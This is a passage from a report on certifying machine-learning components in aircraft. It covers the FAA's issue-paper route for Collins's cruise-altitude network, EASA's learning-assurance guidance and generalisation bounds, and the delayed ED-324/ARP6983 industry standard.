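- The training data and process, including how Collins collected and selected the data and which tools and settings it used.
- Test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for an advisory function.

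Ford says that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. They recorded their agreement in an issue paper (special project number SP06883WI-Q), which the FAA approved. Under this paper, the FAA accepts these kinds of evidence as a way to show that the neural-network version of RCL meets the regulations. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment, so Collins can presumably use the same method in more than one product.

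The FAA held the network to the full requirements for its level, even though the network was only one component of a larger piece of software.

The published accounts omit the network's size, its inputs, its required accuracy and the number of tests. Another applicant would most want these details because they would show how much evidence the FAA considers enough at level D. An issue paper applies to only one project, so another company would have to negotiate its own agreement.

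### An approved method but no known approved product

An approved issue paper establishes what the applicant must show. The FAA approves the equipment only after accepting the applicant's results. Installing the equipment in an aircraft requires a further approval.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes, and Ford said that "we proved it could be done". Neither reports that the FAA has approved a product containing the network or that one has flown, and there was no public sign of either by late 2026. This does not prove that it hasn't happened, because a small advisory feature inside a larger avionics unit could enter service without attracting much attention. But the case is evidence only that an applicant and the FAA can agree on a method, not that anyone has completed the approval route.

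### No sign of the Overarching Properties or the Abstraction Layer

The published accounts contain no evidence that the Overarching Properties or the Abstraction Layer played a part in the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the white paper, the negotiation and the issue paper without mentioning either text, and neither appears in Evans's report.

Collins knew both the Overarching Properties and the Abstraction Layer, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain why it used neither. It had worked with AdaCore on qualifying the QGen tool through an argument about the Overarching Properties, and it had presented its plan to use automotive components at the webinar on the Abstraction Layer. The Abstraction Layer was unsuitable anyway, because it excludes machine learning and applies to standards. Collins could have used the Overarching Properties, but a structured argument may have seemed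 like unnecessary work for a level D function with a conventional algorithm for comparison.

The white paper can be matched to the properties in retrospect. The description of intended use relates to Intent, and the test results to Correctness. None of the three subjects clearly corresponds to Innocuity, which the FAA considers the hardest property to assure for AI. The issue paper may deal with unwanted behaviour in some other way, but the published accounts do not show how.

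### The policy behind the case

The FAA began preparing its policy in 2022, after an advisory committee recommended work on AI assurance. Staff started writing the roadmap in May 2023, discussed it twice with industry and released it in August 2024 (FAA, 2024).

The roadmap sets out an incremental approach because the FAA doubts that a single guideline could specify the right evidence for every use of AI. The FAA wants to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. It also considers the aircraft and its operation, so for a small drone, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause a loss of control.

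The FAA planned to study three kinds of application: networks that solve equations that take too long or are too difficult to solve in flight, networks that recognise features of an image, and networks that interpret an aircraft's surroundings. RCL seems to belong to the first kind, so experience with it will be of limited help to someone certifying a runway detector, even at the same DAL.

Another principle separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system is fixed before it flies. Its developer may collect data in service and train a better version, but must assure the safety of each version before using it. A learning system continues to change during operation, so its developer cannot check every version in advance and must assure the learning process instead. The FAA thinks learning systems may require new regulations or repeated certification, and has made them a lower priority.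 RCL is a learned system. Ford emphasises that its frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which makes tests repeatable.

The roadmap also describes how individual agreements should lead to general policy:

| Planned document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss it with the FAA early | Draft by the end of 2024 |
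| Policy memo | List points for the FAA and an applicant to consider when they write an issue paper | Draft by the end of 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Turn the lessons of several issue papers into stable policy for a type of use | Early 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | Set out policy agreed with other authorities | None given |

As of late 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published final versions of any of these or a revised roadmap. If few projects have reached an agreement, that could explain the delay, because a position paper needs to draw on several issue papers.

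Other changes could affect the route without settling what evidence a network needs. Head (2025) reported in *The Air Current* that the FAA was preparing an Automation Framework that would set out principles and definitions for approving all types of highly automated aircraft. In Congress, a bill aimed mainly at air taxis would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Both houses were still considering the bill in August 2026 (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require specific criteria for when a question is significant enough to need an issue paper. For now, a neural network would probably meet any reasonable criterion.

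### Six characteristics of a trained model

At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues. The example requirements were invented for this report, and Collins's issue paper may not have used these six characteristics.

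| Characteristic | What it measures | Example for a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | On those data, 99% of answers are within 500 feet of the conventional algorithm's |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour) | Inside the domain, the unit displays an altitude; outside it, the display stays blank |
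| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the average error is below 300 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | Tests give 95% confidence that at most one answer in 1,000 is wrong by more than 2,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight changes the answer by no more than 500 feet |
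| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs | Every combination of weight, temperature and other inputs has a nearby example |

A network can do well on precision but badly on expected error. If it has memorised its training flights, its answers may be almost perfect for those flights but wrong by thousands of feet for new ones.

A team can calculate the level of confidence with the formula given earlier for the runway detector. The example in the table would require 2,995 independent tests with no error of more than 2,000 feet. With a conventional algorithm to supply the correct answers, a team could run that many tests quickly, and even the 3 million needed for a limit of one in a million might be practical. The tests would still have to reflect the mix of flights the aircraft will make.

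Data completeness becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. If a network has five inputs and the team divides the range of each into 20 intervals, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Adding the wind at five altitudes would make ten inputs and about 10 trillion combinations. The team would have to leave out combinations that cannot occur, use wider intervals or justify testing only a sample. Counting combinations this way is unworkable for a camera image, because every pixel is an input.

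The training examples must cover the whole domain and be well distributed across it. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that too many examples from one part of the domain can bias a model. For instance, a network trained mostly on heavy aircraft might be less accurate for light ones, even if the data included both.

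### Closer to evidence than the three properties

The FAA's list of characteristics is more specific than the Overarching Properties about what to measure. The definition of Correctness, for example, does not mention error rates or sensitivity, but an applicant who starts from the list knows that the FAA will expect figures for both.

The list also makes unintended behaviour easier to test. Innocuity is hard to apply to a network because nobody can identify its surplus parts. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour depends on the inputs instead, so a team can feed the cruise-altitude network a temperature outside its domain and see whether the display stays blank.

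But this definition counts everything the network does inside its domain as intended, even a bizarre answer to an ordinary input. If a runway detector approved for daylight mistook a motorway for a runway at noon, the mistake would count only as an error. The detector might still meet a requirement for average error if thousands of its other answers were correct, so the applicant would also need a requirement limiting the worst or most dangerous errors.

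The list does not replace Intent either. Precision compares the network's outputs with the expected outputs in the data, so it cannot reveal errors in the expected outputs. Suppose the conventional algorithm finds the altitude that uses the least fuel, but the airline wants the lowest total cost, including the cost of a longer flight. A network could copy the algorithm perfectly and score well on all six characteristics while recommending the wrong altitude for the airline.

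Most of the figures are also still open to negotiation. The FAA has published no general limits for error or sensitivity, and the definitions do not vary with the DAL. Even a sensitivity limit that looks reasonable can rule out harmless behavior. If the unit offers only 35,000 and 37,000 feet, a tiny change in weight can move the calculated optimum from just below 36,000 feet to just above it, which changes the recommendation by 2,000 feet. The conventional algorithm would do the same, and fuel use would be nearly the same at either altitude. The applicant and the FAA would have to agree to measure sensitivity before rounding, or to limit the wasted fuel instead.

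Pham argues that verification should not depend on how a developer built an item, because the item's requirements come from the system around it. This is a good argument for judging a network by its performance, and it fits level D, where DO-178C requires little scrutiny of a program's internals. It is less convincing at higher levels, where an applicant who measured only inputs and outputs would still need a substitute for tracing and structural coverage.

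### The state of the verification methods

The FAA's research does not yet offer a complete replacement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, reviews current verification methods and ways to reduce the remaining risk. It concludes that safety-critical uses will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommends new standards specific to AI and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

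The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report is a better guide to the methods available when the FAA issued its roadmap than to those of 2026. Its conclusion still fits the roadmap's timetable. In 2024 the FAA thought authorities might have common methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

One method in the report is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a system's output during flight and switches to a safer alternative when necessary. For RCL, conventional software could compare each recommendation with the highest altitude the aircraft can safely reach at its current weight, and blank the display if the recommendation was higher. The monitor would be simple because the pilot can manage without a recommendation. It would not catch an altitude that was safe but wasteful.

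The roadmap raises the question of why, in such designs, a backup that can guarantee safe performance shouldn't be the main system. RCL still needs its network because the backup, a blank display, is safe but useless. The runway-alignment system's backup would have to steer or stop the aircraft, and a conventional program that could do this reliably might make the network unnecessary.

Mathematical proof is another possible means of compliance, which the abstract of the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* calls promising. Engineers might prove that a cruise-altitude network never recommends more than a certain altitude for any weight and temperature within given ranges. They could also prove a limit on its sensitivity. They would still have to estimate the expected error statistically, because it depends on how often an aircraft meets each set of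 conditions.

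## EASA's learning assurance and the joint industry standard

EASA published what it expected of every applicant before it had approved any machine-learning system, whereas Collins and the FAA agreed privately on the evidence for one network. In its main document, a concept paper from March 2024, EASA lists objectives for machine-learning applications in all the areas it regulates, from cockpits to maintenance. EASA developed this guidance separately from the Abstraction Layer.

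An earlier edition, from 2021, covered only AI that assists people. Before that, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that makes camera-based aids for pilots, had carried out two joint studies. They examined whether developers could guarantee a neural network's performance and how far existing guidance applied to such networks.

The paper classifies applications by how people and the AI share the work. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI can decide or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3, which the 2024 paper leaves for later, needs little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the DALs, so a Level 1 system that only warns the pilot may still need to be developed to DAL C.

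The paper centres on learning assurance. The definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues covers all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new inputs and be robust. The first part closely follows the definition of development assurance. The rest is new, because a conventional program has no training examples to generalise from.

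### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, dividing the system's requirements into smaller pieces down the left side and testing each piece, then the whole, up the right. EASA adds a second V underneath for the trained model, which turns the diagram into a W. In *MLEAP* (2024), a research project managed by EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues draw a line between the two Vs, with ordinary development assurance applying above it and learning assurance below.

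For the runway detector discussed earlier, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The team derives the network's requirements from those of the system, including the operational design domain and the permitted rates of misses and false reports.
2. It collects, labels and prepares images, and keeps the training, validation and test sets apart.
3. It chooses a type of network and a training method, trains the model and verifies the result.
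4. It converts the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verifies that version too.
5. It makes an independent check of the data and the learning.
6. It integrates the model into the system and returns to conventional testing.

The table explains the objectives that matter most in the lower V, following Bezzecchi and colleagues. The last column is illustrative.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | What the runway team might do |
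|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define the quality the data need, including completeness and correct labels, and verify the data | Set a minimum number of approaches in rain and low sun, and have a second person check the labels |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operations | Count misses and false reports at airports that were not in the training set |
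| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them | Record the version of every training tool |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation | Calculate how much worse the network could perform on new images |
| LM-06 | Document each change between the trained and installed models, and show that none makes the model worse | Run the same images through both versions |

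Objective LM-03 requires qualified tools if an applicant wants credit for a training process that reliably produces good models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would prefer applicants to rely less on the training environment and focus on the frozen model. If the applicant later moves that model to a different processor, it must work out which objectives to repeat.

EASA has also changed what developers trace. Because they cannot link a weight to a requirement, they document which data and training runs produced each version of the model. This record helps engineers investigate faults and reproduce a model. Unlike the tracing for the caution light, however, even a complete record would not expose unwanted behaviour such as mistaking a lit motorway for a runway.

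The concept paper includes two more safeguards against such habits. Developers must be able to explain the model's behaviour well enough to justify it, perhaps with heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced an answer. They must also decide whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection. Monzon Diaz, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* (2023), gives the example of a real-time monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. Designing such a backup is still difficult, as it was in the runway-alignment study.

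The objectives describe what evidence to produce in more detail than how to get from one stage to the next. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* criticises the limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into a domain for the network and then into the network itself. For example, the runway team assumes "daylight approaches", but someone still has to translate that into sun angles, brightness and the images to collect.

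### Putting a number on generalisation

Objective LM-04 is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the team counts each answer as right or wrong. Let *R* be the network's true error rate over all the images it could receive in service, and *R̂* its error rate on *n* training images. *R* is usually higher, because training fitted the weights to those images. A generalisation bound is a limit *ε* on the difference between *R* and *R̂*, which holds with a stated probability.

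For a single network that the team chose before it looked at the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

P(*R* − *R̂* > *ε*) ≤ e^(−2*nε*²)

Training does not choose in advance. It searches a vast number of possible networks for one that suits the data, so the bound must hold for all of them at once. With *M* possible networks, the right-hand side becomes *M* times as large. If the team accepts a probability *δ* that the bound fails, then:

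*ε* = √[(ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

The runway-alignment network that GE studied is tiny by the standards of computer vision, with about 2,300 weights and biases. If the computer stores each as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2⁷³⁶⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln *M* is about 51,000. The network had 179,327 training images. Even if these were all independent, the formula gives *ε* ≈ 0.38 at 95% confidence, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 38% of new images. Reducing *ε* to one in a thousand would require more than 25 billion independent images.

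Testing the finished network on separate images gives a much tighter bound. The team fixes the network before looking at the test data, so *M* is 1. With GE's 26,396 test images, *ε* falls to about 0.0075. That is one-fiftieth of the training bound, even though the test set has only about a seventh as many images as the training set. If the network made no errors on the test images, the formula used earlier for the runway detector would give an even lower limit.

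One reason EASA wants more than a large test is that a test measures only the model that the team tested, while a useful bound could also help explain why the training method should work. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants would typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. Researchers have tried to improve the theoretical part by replacing the count of possible networks with a measure of the trained network's complexity, such as the norm (overall size) of its weights.

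MLEAP was meant to find practical ways to meet this and other objectives. Galibert and colleagues, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, worked on the project for two years. They reviewed and classified the known kinds of bound, and listed misunderstanding them among the pitfalls of current practice. Some norm-based measures, for example, correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that used one to choose between two networks could pick the network that performed worse on new data and cite the measure as evidence for it.

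The project also offers a general development procedure, with ways to detect a model that has memorised its training data or learned too little from it. The procedure is useful, but it doesn't give an applicant a number to put in a safety case. For now, a separate test set looks like the most dependable source of that number.

Like the earlier test formula, both kinds of bound assume that the data represent the conditions the system will meet in operation. All of GE's images showed one simulated runway, so even a perfect bound would not apply to another airport. LM-04 therefore depends on the objectives for data quality.

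### How complete is a data set?

Galibert and colleagues looked at this too. They identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. They tried the most promising methods on small data sets first, then larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong
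- detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%
- imitating the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones

None of the methods isolated any of the factors. Most had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, so experts had to interpret their results carefully. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech produced nothing helpful. Galibert and colleagues still found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods altogether.

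They recommend using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's mistakes to find where more data are needed. The runway team might start by collecting images in every kind of permitted weather, then discover from the errors that it needs more images of wet runways in low sun. This is sensible, but it cannot reveal a condition that the team left out of both the domain and the tests.

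### What EASA will accept first

The concept paper covers only systems that use supervised learning and complete it before entering service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also initially refuse applications in which the machine-learning part includes any item at DAL A or B. GE's runway-alignment system and the emergency-lighting version of ADIMA would be ineligible, while Collins's altitude function and ADIMA's cabin lighting would be within the limits.

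These limits apply even when the network is a small part of a larger system. The network must still meet the full requirements of its assigned level. The FAA applied the same rule to Collins.

The restriction seems reasonable, because neither tests nor known generalisation bounds come close to what DAL A would need. EASA intends to revisit the limits as methods improve.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or knowledge) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The draft only proposes technical guidance, so an applicant could not treat it as permission to certify a pilotless aircraft.

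### From guidance to real projects

The concept paper has no legal force of its own. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and does not promise approval to applicants who follow it. The paper takes effect in a project through one of two older instruments.

A special condition is an extra airworthiness requirement that EASA imposes when the existing rules don't adequately cover a new feature. Monzon Diaz describes SC-AI-01, a special condition for machine learning that requires applicants to use the 2021 edition of the concept paper. The condition supplements CS 23.2500 and CS 23.2510, two general rules on the systems of smaller aeroplanes that don't cover topics such as explaining an AI's output. EASA can also cite the concept paper in a certification review item, its counterpart to the FAA's issue paper, when it agrees the details with an applicant.

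Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied in this way, and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of that year. The best-documented candidate is Daedalean's visual traffic detector, which uses cameras to find nearby aircraft. The trade news service AIN reported in June 2025 that the FAA and EASA were working together on two versions at DAL C, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Officials had completed two of the four planned audits, and Daedalean hoped for certification by the end of 2025. In October, the American pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

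There is no public sign that the approval came by the deadline or during 2026, and a company would have good reason to publicise the first approval of its kind.

AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported the approval of a runway-overrun warning system in July, but the report is not evidence that EASA approved a trained model. It says only that the system uses "predictive algorithms", and a conventional program can predict where an aircraft will stop from its speed, height and the length of the runway. The system's approval could easily be mistaken for the first of an AI system because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named such systems as the likely first use of AI, ahead of traffic detection.

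### The rules in preparation

EASA wants to replace these case-by-case arrangements with permanent rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link the task to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA has to develop aviation rules that respond to them.

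The work has two stages, the first of which is NPA 2025-07, a proposal published on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers Levels 1 and 2. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and build this framework into the rules for each area of aviation. An applicant needs both stages, because the first does not cover how the specifications fit with existing requirements, such as those for large aeroplanes.

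Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal by 10 September. EASA's paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific authorities that week also listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026). Special conditions and review items therefore remained the way to apply the guidance to a project.

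Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon as members of the group that helped develop the first proposal. Membership does not commit the FAA to adopting the result, but it gives it and EASA a chance to find disagreements early.

### A layer between system and item

Neither the concept paper nor the draft rules give developers a complete method, and EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the detail. The main candidate, ED-324, comes from the joint committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns. SAE will publish the standard as ARP6983.

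SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, inserts a "machine learning constituent" between the system, covered by ARP4754, and its items, covered by DO-178C and DO-254. The constituent consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, and developers assure it as a single unit. After designing and training the model, they implement it in ordinary items, to which DO-178C and DO-254 apply.

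Because the new standard includes data processing, developers would treat the shrinking of camera images and the network together. GE's runway-alignment team left the shrinking to be verified separately.

The constituent may contain several items, as in a camera-based detector with its own processor and supporting software. It may also be part of a single item, as a small altitude network inside a larger avionics program probably would be. Developers therefore do not have to split a program just because one part of it was trained.

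The first issue of the standard has much the same limits as EASA's early policy. It covers supervised learning completed before use. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment assigns a level above DAL C, which leaves DAL C and D for airborne systems. The objectives vary with the level. The committee left human factors and information security for separate work, so an applicant in Europe would still need to cover those parts of EASA's guidance by other means.

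The committee says a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model can make mistakes and still be correct, because the requirements include the permitted errors. For example, a runway detector that misses one runway in 2,000 is correct if its requirement allows it to miss one in 1,000.

### The missed publication date

The committee has been working since 2019. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to wider comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

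It missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that June. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of how reinforcement learning would fit are not due until mid-2027. Even if the committee meets the new date, the first users will have no worked examples for about six months.

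Timing is a concern for EASA because its plans depend on the standard. The concept paper relies on industry standards and research to complete some of its means of compliance, and MLEAP has not filled the gap. If EASA finished its rules before the standard was ready, applicants would have binding objectives without an agreed way to meet them. If EASA waited, applicants would have to work under special conditions for longer. Even after the standard is published, the authorities must still decide whether to recognise it, and with what additions.

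### Process or finished model

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on process. The FAA would rather see evidence about the model that will fly, such as figures for the six characteristics it has described to industry.

The committee could reply that its draft does both. The draft calls its approach "performance-based" and expects developers to set performance requirements at system level. But it also describes the standard as a process for controlling development, and many of its safeguards are controls of that kind, so the FAA's objection has some merit.

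Evidence about the finished model has limits too, because an assessor can't judge a test result without knowing how the team collected, labelled and separated the data. If training images leaked into the test set, a low error rate would mean very little. An applicant could reasonably use ED-324 to organise and document the work, then offer the FAA's measurements as the main evidence that the model is good enough.

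The two sides are still talking despite the disagreement. Pham, the FAA's machine-learning adviser, invited the committee to present the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025, and in its roadmap the agency favours industry standards in general. The FAA could still ask for additional tests or decline to recognise parts of the standard.

### Could the Abstraction Layer assess ED-324?

The Abstraction Layer formally could not be used to judge ED-324, because its text excludes machine learning. It is also meant for judging replacements for DO-178C or DO-254, whereas ED-324 is used alongside both. The main new material in ED-324 concerns a layer above or within the item.

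If a team tried anyway, the criteria for configuration management, problem reporting and process assurance would apply with little change, since developers need to control versions of a data set much as they do versions of code. The criteria for tracing code to requirements and finding unintended functions would give the same poor results as in the runway example. The assessors would learn nothing new from the low score, because the committee started from the fact that trained models cannot meet those requirements.

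The way the task force derived its criteria might be more useful than the criteria themselves. Under LM-04, for instance, developers calculate how far performance could fall on new data. Their goal is to gain confidence in the model beyond its training examples, which are only a sample. An assessor could use the same goal to judge a machine-learning standard from the car industry, even if that standard used a different calculation.

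Criteria derived from ED-324 today would still lack the record of safe use that the Abstraction Layer relies on. ED-324 is a draft, and there are no approved products to show whether its objectives are the right ones.
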